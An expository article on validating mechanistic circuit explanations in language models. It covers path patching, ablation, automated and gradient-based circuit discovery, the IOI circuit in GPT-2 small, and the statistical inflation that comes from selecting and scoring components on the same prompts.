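# In-sample path influence and held-out causal necessity in validating mechanistic explanations of model behaviour

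## What a circuit claim says and how it is tested

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal computations. Many of their explanations describe a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that they claim produces a given behaviour, such as finishing a sentence with the right name. Researchers first described circuits in image-recognition networks and later in language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists circuits for copying repeated text, identifying the indirect object of a sentence and doing arithmetic among the early language-model results.

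A circuit claim is a causal claim, so researchers test it by interfering with the network while it runs and recording how the output changes. Such experiments can measure in-sample path influence, which is how much the output changes when a researcher replaces the signal along one route through the network, using the same prompts that were used to find the circuit. They can also measure held-out causal necessity, which is how much the behaviour breaks down when a researcher disables the whole circuit, using prompts that were not used to find it.

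The second is a much stronger result, but papers do not always word the two differently. In a pilot study, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the reported method supports. Common patterns included presenting intervention results as the discovery of "the" circuit and stating findings from a single distribution of prompts as if they held generally. They attributed this more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings.

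### The model as a graph

The language models in this literature are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 that is often studied, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in total.

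*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer's layers as communicating through a shared channel, the residual stream. Each head and MLP reads its input from the stream and adds its output back to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier components. Because the heads in a layer run in parallel and their outputs add up, a researcher can subtract or replace one head's contribution and leave the rest of the sum unchanged.

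It also means that any component can in principle use what any earlier component wrote. Elhage and colleagues multiplied out the equations of a small transformer without MLPs and obtained a sum with one term for each route from input to output. One route goes directly from the input token to the output, and one goes through each head. Larger models have many more routes, since a signal can go through or bypass a component at every layer. MLPs are non-linear, so in a full model the routes' contributions no longer add up exactly, but the network can still be viewed as a set of routes.

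Researchers draw a model's computation as a graph. Its nodes are the components, usually attention heads and MLP layers. An edge runs from one component to a later one that reads its output from the residual stream. A path is a chain of edges from an input or a component to the output. *Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) points out that a description in terms of paths can be more detailed than a list of components, because it can specify that a head matters only through its effect on one particular later head.

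A circuit is a subgraph of the model, but papers differ on what the subgraph must do. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) defines a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses an operational definition, a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance on a task. Under the operational definition, a model may contain several circuits for one task, and none of them need be indispensable, whereas "responsible for" suggests a stronger claim.

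Test results also depend on whether components or edges are preserved. If a circuit consists of edges, a test can preserve only those edges, or it can preserve every outgoing edge of any component where a circuit edge starts. Makou and colleagues scored the same circuits both ways and found that the second, looser test raised their apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Much of the accuracy measured with the looser test therefore comes from edges that the discovery method had excluded.

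### A worked example: indirect object identification

The best-known circuit in a language model is the one Wang and colleagues published for indirect object identification (IOI). The task is to supply the next name in a text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. This text is a clean prompt, meaning one that elicits the behaviour. A corrupted prompt keeps the form of the sentence but changes it so that "Mary" is no longer the right answer. Wang and colleagues used three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to".

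They scored the model by the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Anything that raises both logits equally, such as a component that only detects that a name should come next, leaves the difference unchanged. Over 100,000 generated sentences, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56, equivalent to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name, and it gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

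A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues claimed that 26 attention heads in seven classes carry out this procedure. They worked backwards, looking first for heads that directly affect the logits, then for the heads that feed those, and so on towards the input. In the table, "9.6" means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

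| Class | Heads | Role on the Mary and John sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", signal that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Produce the same signal by another route, using the previous token heads |
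| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Write against the name they attend to, lowering the model's confidence |
| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over when the name movers are out of action |

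The circuit claim covers only which heads matter for IOI when the MLPs are running. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running when they tested the circuit. When they disabled all MLPs after the first layer, the model could no longer do IOI at all, so the heads are not enough on their own.

### Patching and ablation

Most of the evidence comes from patching, which replaces an activation (the output of some component) in one run with its value from another run. In a basic experiment, the researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and the corrupted prompt, storing the activations from each, and then reruns one of the prompts with a chosen activation swapped in from the other. Components downstream of the swap compute as usual on the altered input.

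The swap can go in either direction. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls putting a corrupted activation into the clean run "noising" and putting a clean activation into the corrupted run "denoising". If replacing head 9.9's clean output with its output from the Charlie sentence makes the preference for "Mary" collapse, something in the clean output was needed to maintain the behaviour. In denoising, a clean activation was enough to restore the preference for "Mary" if inserting it brings that preference back.

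Noising and denoising the same component can give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the completion. Denoising the neuron restores it, but denoising only the head does not, because "Peace" is still missing. If a model instead has two components that can each produce the behaviour alone, denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising one at a time has no effect because the other still works. A researcher who ran only that noising experiment would conclude that neither component mattered.

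The result also depends on how the two prompts differ. If the corrupted sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", the names and their order stay the same and only the repeated name changes. Patching will then not detect a component that only registers which two names are present. Heimersheim and Nanda advise making small changes when searching for a circuit and a wide range of changes when confirming one.

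Path patching restricts the intervention to a chosen path through the model. Wang and colleagues replaced a head's output with its value from the corrupted run, but let the change reach only chosen receivers, holding the other heads at their clean values as it propagated to them. They measured the path's influence as the resulting change in logit difference.

Ablation removes a component's information by replacing its activation with zero, an average or a value from another prompt. Wang and colleagues used the average over three-name sentences built on the same template. This erases which names occur and whether one repeats, but keeps the sentence's grammar, which later components may rely on. The choice of replacement value can change the test's result, sometimes greatly.

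### What the standard criteria measure

M is the full model, C is the circuit, and F is the average logit difference that remains after an ablation. F(M) is 3.56 in the IOI case.

A test of causal sufficiency ablates everything outside the circuit and measures the circuit's score, F(C). Faithfulness is how close F(C) comes to the full model's score, F(M). For the 26-head circuit, the test ablated all the other heads. The gap |F(M) − F(C)| was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

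A circuit can have high faithfulness even if it leaves out heads that can do the task. Wang and colleagues also tried a smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, and its gap was only 0.1. Judged by faithfulness alone, this circuit is at least as good as the larger one.

To test causal necessity, the researcher instead ablates the circuit and leaves the rest of the model running. The score is F(M \ C), the logit difference of the model without its circuit. If it falls to about the level of a model with all the relevant heads disabled, the circuit is necessary for the behaviour. If it stays near the full model's 3.56, the model has another way of doing the task, even if the circuit is faithful.

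F is an average, so a value of half the original score could mean that the score halves on every prompt or that half the prompts fail completely. Joshi and colleagues hold that necessity in the strict sense is a claim about an individual prompt, namely that the output on that input would have been different without these components. They add that such a claim has to specify what else stays fixed. Researchers can run a network on the same input with and without any stated ablation and report the results prompt by prompt, but those results are still relative to that ablation.

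Completeness is the criterion in the IOI paper that comes closest to necessity. For every subset K of the circuit C, the researcher ablates K once in the isolated circuit and once in the full model M. The difference in task performance, |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|, should be small. The case K = C is the necessity test, because it ablates the whole circuit from the full model. If a model contains two separate circuits that can each do the task and the researcher has found only one, ablating that one leaves nothing of the isolated circuit, but the full model still performs perfectly well, so the difference is large.

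A circuit with 26 members has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested only a sample. The differences were small for random subsets and for whole classes of heads, but a greedy search for bad cases found subsets with differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. They reported that the circuit had failed their hardest test. They plotted the empty set, the random and greedy subsets, and the classes of heads, but not K = C, the removal of the whole circuit.

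Minimality tests whether a circuit contains unnecessary components. For each component v, there should be some set K of other circuit components such that ablating v makes a clear difference once K has been ablated. Everything outside the circuit stays ablated. K can be chosen separately for each v because components that duplicate one another show their contributions only when the others are absent. All 26 heads passed, some by as little as 1% of the original score. Passing shows that a head contributes something inside the isolated circuit, but not that the full model needs it.

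### Discovery prompts and held-out prompts

All of these scores are averages over a set of prompts. The discovery set contains the prompts used to choose the circuit, and a measurement on it is in-sample. A held-out set contains prompts that were not used to choose the circuit, the intervention site, the metric or the thresholds.

Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, filled with 100 first names and short lists of places and objects, and used the same distribution to find the circuit and to score it. Testing on new sentences from that distribution, with new combinations of names, would offer some protection against a circuit that overfits a particular sample, but could not show that the circuit handles wording outside the 15 templates. Held-out prompts can thus differ from the search prompts by a little or a lot, and a claim to have used them means little unless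 the researcher states what was new about them.

The paper includes one test on prompts outside its templates. Since the circuit relies on detecting a duplicated name, Wang and colleagues reasoned that repeating the other name should confuse the model. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, the model preferred "John" 23% of the time, against under 1% normally. Adding a sentence about John instead did not have this effect. This successful prediction on new prompts supports the duplicate-detection account, though they concede that someone could have found the examples without the circuit. The test measured the intact model's behaviour and did not include ablating the 26 heads on those prompts.

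Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues make the dataset part of the definition of a behaviour, and warn that an explanation accurate on one dataset will not in general transfer to another. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) gives a drastic example from subject–verb agreement, where the metric was the probability of the plural verb minus that of the singular. On one prompt, the full model scored 0.120 and the circuit found on that prompt scored 0.072. A circuit found on another prompt for the same task scored −0.224, which means the wrong verb got the higher probability. This is a single pair, chosen because it is striking, and each circuit came from just one prompt. Searches that average over many prompts should give steadier results.

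### Four combinations of data and claim

In-sample path influence and held-out causal necessity differ in both the prompts the researcher measures on and the intervention applied. Pairing each set of prompts with each intervention gives four quantities.

| | Influence: replace the signal along one path | Necessity: ablate the circuit and leave the rest of the model running |
|---|---|---|
| **Discovery set** | In-sample path influence: how far this path moves the output on the prompts used in the search | In-sample necessity: how far the behaviour fails without the circuit on the prompts used in the search |
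| **Held-out set** | Held-out path influence: how far the same path moves the output on new prompts | Held-out causal necessity: how far the behaviour fails without the circuit on new prompts |

For IOI, in-sample influence is the drop in logit difference when a researcher corrupts the path from head 9.9 to the logits in sentences from the 15 templates. Held-out influence is the same drop measured on sentences with a new construction. To test in-sample necessity, the researcher ablates all 26 heads on the original templates, lets the activations of the other 118 heads and the MLPs change in response, and records how much of the original logit difference of 3.56 remains. The test of held-out necessity repeats that ablation on the new construction, with the list of heads and the ablation method fixed in advance.

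Inferring held-out necessity from in-sample influence can fail even if the prompts stay the same, because a path can influence the output without being necessary. Suppose a path supplies 3 of the model's 3.5 units of logit difference, and a second path supplies nothing unless the first is removed, in which case it supplies 3 units. Path patching with the rest of the model held fixed gives the first path an influence of 3, but removing that path and letting the model recompute barely changes the logit difference. GPT-2 small comes close to this case. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5% because backup heads took over.

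It can also fail because of the data, even when the model has no second route. Suppose the indirect object is always the first name in the discovery prompts, and a head always copies the first name. On those prompts the head has a large influence, and the behaviour collapses without it. In a sentence that begins "When John and Mary", where Mary is the indirect object, the same head promotes "John", and ablating it improves the model's performance. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by including both name orders in their templates. But researchers can balance only the features they think of, and a search over many components may also select some whose effects were large by chance.

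The two failures are independent, so evidence against one is not evidence against the other. Joshi and colleagues accordingly list generalising from tested prompts to prompts in general and inferring necessity from sufficiency as separate gaps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, calls for evidence on both: patching should restore the behaviour, ablation should destroy it, a simpler replacement circuit should preserve it, and the effect should generalise to held-out examples.

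The two intermediate measurements help explain why a circuit with strong in-sample influence can have almost no held-out necessity. If ablating the circuit has little effect even on the discovery set, either the model already had another route to the behaviour on those prompts, or the path mattered less than its influence suggested. In either case, collecting more varied prompts will not validate the claim. If ablation disrupts the behaviour on the discovery set but not on new prompts, the circuit was needed for the prompts used to select it, and the remaining task is to find out what those prompts had in common.

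## How the influence of a path is measured

To measure a path's influence, a researcher has to replace the signal along that path without disturbing the others. Overwriting a head's output does not isolate one path, because every later component can use that output, so the measured effect combines all the paths from the head to the answer.

### Path patching

Wang and colleagues devised path patching to separate those routes. They picked one attention head as the sender and one or more later points in the model as receivers. A receiver could be the final state of the residual stream, from which the model computes its logits. It could also be one of the three inputs of a later head: its queries (what the head looks for), its keys (what each token position offers as a match) or its values (what the head copies). The procedure takes four forward passes, or runs of the model from input to output:

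1. Run the corrupted prompt and store all activations.
2. Run the clean prompt and store all activations.
3. Run the clean prompt again, giving the sender its corrupted output and holding every other head at its clean output. Record what the receiver's input becomes.
4. Run the clean prompt once more, changing only the receiver's input to the recorded value. Let everything after the receiver recompute, and read the logit difference.

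Holding the other heads fixed in step 3 blocks any route to the receiver through another head. The MLPs are not held fixed, so a signal that travels from the sender through an MLP to the receiver counts as part of the direct path. Wang and colleagues averaged the resulting change over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

With the final residual stream as the receiver, replacing the signal from any of the three name movers greatly reduced the logit difference, while replacing the signal from either negative name mover increased it. Repeating the test with the name movers' queries as the receiver identified the four S-inhibition heads.

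For example, in a small made-up network, component B copies component A, so B = A. The output depends on both components, with y = 2B + A. On the clean prompt, A is 1, so B is 1 and y is 3. On the corrupted prompt, A, B and y are all 0.

| Replacement | A as B receives it | A as the output receives it | y | Drop in y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Path through B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
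| Direct path | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| A everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The path through B accounts for 2 of the total effect of 3, and the direct path accounts for 1. Ordinary patching of A would give only the total. The two effects add up to the total here because the output is a plain sum, but they may not when components interact.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the technique from one sender and its receivers to any set of paths. They rewrite the graph so that every path has its own copy of the input. In the made-up network, y = 2B + A becomes y = 2x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is the copy that travels through B and x₂ is the copy that goes straight to the output. A researcher can then set any of the copies to the corrupted value. The result is a deterministic version of what the computer scientist Judea Pearl called a path-specific effect.

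Researchers can therefore test a whole explanation at once by corrupting every path it leaves out and measuring how much the output changes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did this for induction heads, which help a model continue repeated text, such as by predicting "athan" after "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N". On the standard account, an earlier head marks each token with the token before it, and the induction head finds the position whose mark matches the current token and copies the token there. In a two-layer model without MLPs, the paths in that account explained 28.2% of the induction heads' effect, where 0% is as inaccurate as assuming that the heads do nothing and 100% is a perfect match. This first version of the account included paths that matter but left out most of what the heads were doing. The account improved when the researchers refined it.

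### Automated search by removing edges

Testing connections (edges) one by one is slow because each needs its own runs over the whole set of prompts. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small.

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It starts with the full graph and works from the output back towards the input. At each component, it replaces the activation of each incoming edge in turn with the value from the corrupted prompt. If the model's output changes by more than a threshold, ACDC restores the edge's clean value. Otherwise, the edge stays corrupted for the rest of the search. The edges that keep their clean values form the circuit. The change in output is usually measured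 by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

In the Greater-Than task, GPT-2 small has to continue a text like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. On two tiny transformers that researchers had compiled to run a known algorithm, however, ACDC performed poorly when it patched in activations from corrupted prompts and perfectly when it patched in zeros. Conmy and colleagues report that all the methods they compared were very sensitive to the choice of corrupted prompts.

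An edge's score in ACDC also differs from its influence in the intact model. By the time the algorithm reaches an edge, it has already corrupted many others, and the score measures only the extra damage. The order of removal can therefore matter. In one of the ACDC paper's tasks, changing the order in which the algorithm tried the edges into a component changed the result.

### Estimating effects from gradients

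Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every edge at once instead of measuring each one. It uses the gradient, the rate at which the output metric changes for a very small change in an activation. One backward pass through the model computes the gradients for all activations together. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the idea to edges, building on a faster form of patching that Neel Nanda had proposed. The score of an edge from component u to component v is

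score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∂L/∂v

Here zᵤ is the output of u on the clean prompt, z′ᵤ is its output on the corrupted prompt, and ∂L/∂v is the gradient of the metric L with respect to the input of v, taken on the clean prompt. The formula multiplies the change in u's output by this gradient. For the edge from A to B in the made-up network, it gives (0 − 1) × 2 = −2, which is exact because that network is linear. Two forward passes and one backward pass yield scores for all edges, and the researcher keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores.

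Averaged over three tasks, EAP recovered the circuits from earlier manual work better than ACDC did. However, on a task of completing Python documentation in a small model, Syed and colleagues found that EAP scores were poor estimates of patching effects. The scores explained only about a quarter of the variance in the measured effects (R² = 0.27) and overestimated them by about a factor of two. EAP can recover circuits despite these errors because choosing a circuit requires only a rough ranking of edges. Agreement with manual work is also a weak test, since, as Syed and colleagues point out, the circuits that humans found are imperfect too.

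A straight-line estimate is inaccurate where the response bends. Take y = min(1, 2z), which has slope 2 until z reaches ½ and is flat after that. Suppose z is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt. Replacing the clean value with the corrupted one lowers y from 1 to 0, so the true effect has size 1. But the slope at z = 1 is 0, so EAP gives (0 − 1) × 0 = 0, and the edge is left out of the circuit even though the output depends entirely on it. If the clean value is patched into the corrupted prompt instead, the slope at z = 0 is 2, so the estimate is twice the true effect.

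The same problem rules out KL divergence as a metric for plain EAP. Without a patch, the model's divergence from itself is zero, which is the minimum, so the gradient and every edge's score are also zero.

Hanna and colleagues addressed this with EAP-IG, which borrows a technique called integrated gradients. It averages the gradient over m points between the corrupted input z′ and the clean input z:

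score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L/∂v, with the gradient taken at the input z′ + (k/m)(z − z′) for k = 1, …, m

In the example, the slope is 2 over half the distance and 0 over the other half. The average slope is 1, which gives the correct effect size of 1. With m = 5, which Hanna and colleagues chose, the slopes at the five points are 2, 2, 0, 0 and 0, so the estimate is 0.8.

In real models, the average that EAP-IG computes need not equal an edge's own effect, even with many steps. EAP-IG blends the input embeddings (the vectors for the prompt's tokens), which shifts every activation in the model together, while patching an edge shifts only the signal on that edge. Hanna and colleagues compared both methods with measured patching effects on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They found that EAP-IG did not consistently have the smaller estimation error, but its scores correlated better with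 the measured effects, with correlations above 0.8 on every task, and it was better at identifying the few dozen most important edges.

Those edges matter most for building a circuit, and EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on all six tasks. The gap was large for subject–verb agreement, where EAP found no faithful circuit with fewer than 1,000 edges. Unlike EAP, all the other methods gave a high score to the edge from the input embeddings into the first MLP, which the circuit needed to work. On IOI, however, EAP and EAP-IG both levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits that used measured effects quickly passed 0.8.

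A more faithful circuit does not always come from better scores. In a task where the model names a word's category ("diamonds, and other" should lead to "gems"), an EAP-IG circuit matched the full model's performance, but circuits based on measured effects did not. Hanna and colleagues suspect that the EAP-IG circuit may have left out important heads that work against the right answer. EAP-IG circuits can also change with the sample of prompts.

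Standard EAP introduces a further error by summing an edge's scores over all token positions, so +100 at one position and −100 at another cancel out. An edge with small effects at many positions can also outrank an edge with one large effect. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on IOI with and without this cancellation. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% between rankings made in the same way from different subsets of the data. When they scored each position separately on the Greater-Than task, they reached similar faithfulness with far fewer edges.

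### Where the gradient error comes from

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced the error of attribution patching to its source and proposed a correction. When a patch changes an activation by an amount δ, a Taylor expansion splits the effect on the metric M into three parts:

true effect = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Attribution patching keeps only the first-order term, which is the gradient times the change in activation. The second-order term uses the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. For example, if y = z², and z is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt, the true change in y is −1. The gradient at z = 1 is 2, so the first-order term alone gives −2. The second-order term is ½ × 2 × (−1)² = 1, and adding it gives exactly −1.

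Zhang and Wang found that most of the error arises downstream of the patched component, in the layers that process the patched signal. Some earlier corrections used the curvature of the component itself, or local curvature. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole downstream computation was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). A correction based on local curvature gave errors above 750%, which was worse than no correction.

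Their own correction needs only the product of the Hessian with δ, rather than the full Hessian, and this takes one extra backward pass. A single step can overshoot when the replacement is large, so they also split the replacement into several smaller steps and correct each one. The table shows the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

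| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 |

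The five-step version removes most of the error on IOI in two of the three models, but little of it on factual recall, where the corrupted prompt replaces one of the original tokens with a random one. Integrated gradients did no better on factual recall, with an error of 40.57% on Gemma-2-2B.

According to the paper's text, the one-step correction cuts the error on attention heads by 72–90%. In its comparison across models and tasks, however, the cut ranges from about 4% to 92%, and on Pythia-410M the error on IOI doubles. Attribution patching is likely to have large errors on factual recall even after correction.

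The one-step correction also does not help when the response is flat at the starting point. For y = min(1, 2z) at z = 1, the slope and curvature are both zero, so the corrected estimate is still 0. The correction's derivation assumes a smooth function, which this one is not. Taking five smaller steps instead gives an estimate of 0.8.

Zhang and Wang also propose a warning sign, the size of the second part of the expansion relative to the first. It flagged head 4.11 in GPT-2, one of the previous token heads in the IOI circuit. That head ranks 7th by measured effect, but attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. The correction moved it up to 12th. However, the warning sign produces many false alarms. On Pythia-410M, it flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were off by that much.

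### Isolating a whole path

All these gradient methods approximate patching, and patching an edge does not isolate a full path either. In the last step of path patching, everything after the receiver recomputes, so the measured effect includes every route from the receiver to the output. Suppose the made-up network gains a component C that copies B, and the output becomes y = 2B + C + A. Corrupting A only as B receives it sets both B and C to 0 and lowers y from its clean value of 4 to 1. Of that drop of 3, 2 comes from B's direct connection to the output and 1 comes through C.

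Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, short for "Isolating Path Effects", follow the change along one path from the input to the logits. At each component on the path, they compute the output twice, once with the normal input and once with the altered input, and pass only the difference to the next component:

Δb = f_b(x_b + Δa) − f_b(x_b)

Here x_b is the normal input of component b, f_b is the function it computes, and Δa is the change arriving from the component before it. Components off the path keep their clean values. In the extended network, this gives a drop of 2 for the path from A through B to the output, and a separate drop of 1 for the path that also passes through C.

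The number of paths grows exponentially with the model's depth, so Brunello and colleagues search backwards from the logits and extend a partial path only if its effect exceeds a threshold. They assume that a complete path never has a larger effect than the partial path it extends. This assumption can fail when signals cancel. If two components send equal and opposite signals into the same head, the partial path from that head to the logits has no effect, and the search discards the complete paths from both components.

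On IOI, the search recovered 97.5% of the components in the published circuit but only 47.6% of its edges. Brunello and colleagues also entered the method in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which measures how far a circuit's behaviour is from the model's, so lower scores are better. For IOI in GPT-2 small, it scored 0.02, level with the best method in their comparison. In the deeper Qwen-2.5, it scored 0.57, against 0.01 for a version of EAP-IG and 0.72 for a random circuit. They suggest that the search covered too few paths in the larger model. IPE defines path influence more cleanly than edge patching does, but the evidence that it finds good circuits comes from one small model.

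### Attribution graphs

A single head or MLP often has several unrelated functions, so researchers also build graphs from finer units. They train a transcoder, a separate network that imitates an MLP layer using a large set of features. Only a few features are active on any input, and ideally each has a recognisable meaning. Replacing the MLPs with transcoders gives a replacement model. An attribution graph shows how strongly this model's features influence one another and the output on a given prompt.

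Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026), in *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, define the weight of an edge from feature i to feature j as a gradient times an activation:

weight(i → j) = (∂fⱼ/∂fᵢ) · fᵢ

Apart from its sign, this is the attribution patching formula with zero as the corrupted value. It estimates how much feature j's activation would fall if feature i were set to zero, and it has the same errors as attribution patching where feature j responds nonlinearly to feature i.

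The replacement model also differs from the original. Uddin and colleagues report that 15–20% of the variance in the original activations remains unexplained, and their graphs omit attention heads. A transcoder could also match an MLP's output through different steps. An edge weight is therefore a hypothesis about the original model until someone intervenes on that model and checks whether the predicted change occurs.

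*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes some such hypotheses that failed and others that succeeded. The researchers added a vector for a concept such as "bread" to the residual stream of Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. They then scored each transcoder feature by how strongly it pushed the answer directly towards "Yes" or "No".

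Ablation here meant resetting a feature to its value without an injection. Ablating the 200 features with the strongest push towards "Yes" made no meaningful difference to how often the original model reported an injection. Ablating the features with the strongest push towards "No", which the researchers call gates, cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. An injection normally quietens the gates, so resetting them restores the default answer, "No". The same attribution score had selected both groups, and only the intervention revealed that the "Yes" features had no meaningful effect.

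The researchers tested connections between features in the same way. For six concepts, they ablated earlier features that appeared to suppress the leading gate. The gate's activation roughly doubled, from about 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950, while ablating features with weak attribution left it close to its usual level. This is good evidence that the connection exists in the original model. However, ablating the top-ranked of these earlier features reduced detection only modestly, so detection did not depend on any small set of them.

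### What a large score means

A path score measures the effect of one replacement on particular prompts, and the same components can get a very different score with another corrupted input. Wang and colleagues patched the output of the S-inhibition heads using several altered versions of the IOI sentences. The logit difference was 3.55 before patching. Random names in the same arrangement lowered it by 1.10. Swapping the positions of the first two names, so that the heads' signal pointed to the wrong place, lowered it by 4.54. Reversing the signals about both the name and its position lowered it by 6.71. Each figure measures how much the answer depended on the information that the replacement changed, not the heads' influence in general.

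Most scores are averages over prompts. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that a small average effect can hide large effects on some inputs, where the model may be using a different mechanism.

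## Why choosing a circuit and scoring it on the same prompts inflates its effect

A component's average effect on a sample of prompts is an estimate of its average effect on all prompts of that kind. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, describe circuit discovery in these terms. A researcher estimates every component's effect, then applies a rule, such as a threshold, to decide which components to keep. They found that patching effects in GPT-2 small varied widely from one IOI prompt to the next, even when measured exactly instead of approximated with gradients. A sample average therefore depends partly on which prompts happen to be in the sample.

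If a researcher names a head before looking at the data, chance errors in its score cancel out on average. But a search keeps the heads with the highest scores, and a head can score highly because its effect is large or because the sampled prompts happened to raise its score. On average, chance errors therefore make the selected heads' scores too high, a bias statisticians call the winner's curse.

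### The best of 144 useless heads

Suppose a model has 144 heads, none of which affects the behaviour on average. A researcher ablates each head in turn and records how far the log-probability of the right answer drops, in nats (natural-log units). A drop of 0.42 nats cuts the probability by about a third. For each head, the drop varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, and the errors are independent across heads.

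Each head's score, averaged over n prompts, has a standard error of 0.5/√n. The largest of 144 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.64 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring head has an expected score of 2.64 × 0.5/√n.

| Prompts | Standard error of one head's score | Expected score of the best head | Its expected score on fresh prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
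| 10 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.04 | 0 |

With L independent candidates, the inflation is roughly σ√(2 log L / n), where σ is the standard deviation per prompt and n is the number of prompts (Biau, 2026, *The Random Analyst*). The inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, about 226 times its number of heads. If every edge had the same standard deviation of 0.5 nats, the highest-scoring edge with no real effect would score about 0.21 nats on 100 prompts, compared with 0.13 for the highest-scoring head with no real effect.

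The number of false discoveries grows much faster with the number of candidates, which matters because a circuit contains many edges. If the researcher keeps everything that scores more than two standard errors above zero, about 3 of the 144 useless heads and about 740 of the 32,491 useless edges will pass. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of that field, therefore calls for statisticians to develop multiple-testing methods suited to screening thousands of neurons.

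Errors in real models are not independent, because the researcher scores every head on the same prompts. Biau shows that error shared by all candidates does not add to the inflation from searching among them. If the errors of every pair of heads had a correlation of 0.5, the inflation on 100 prompts would fall from 0.13 to about 0.09 nats.

Repeating the whole search does not expose the inflation if researchers compare only effect sizes. Two teams that each searched the 144 useless heads on their own 100 prompts would both report a best effect of about 0.13 nats, but they would have only a 1 in 144 chance of naming the same head. Agreement about which heads matter is better evidence, as is an effect that persists on new prompts. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) found that heads chosen on the discovery prompts in GPT-2 still had an effect on held-out prompts.

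### Shrinking the estimate

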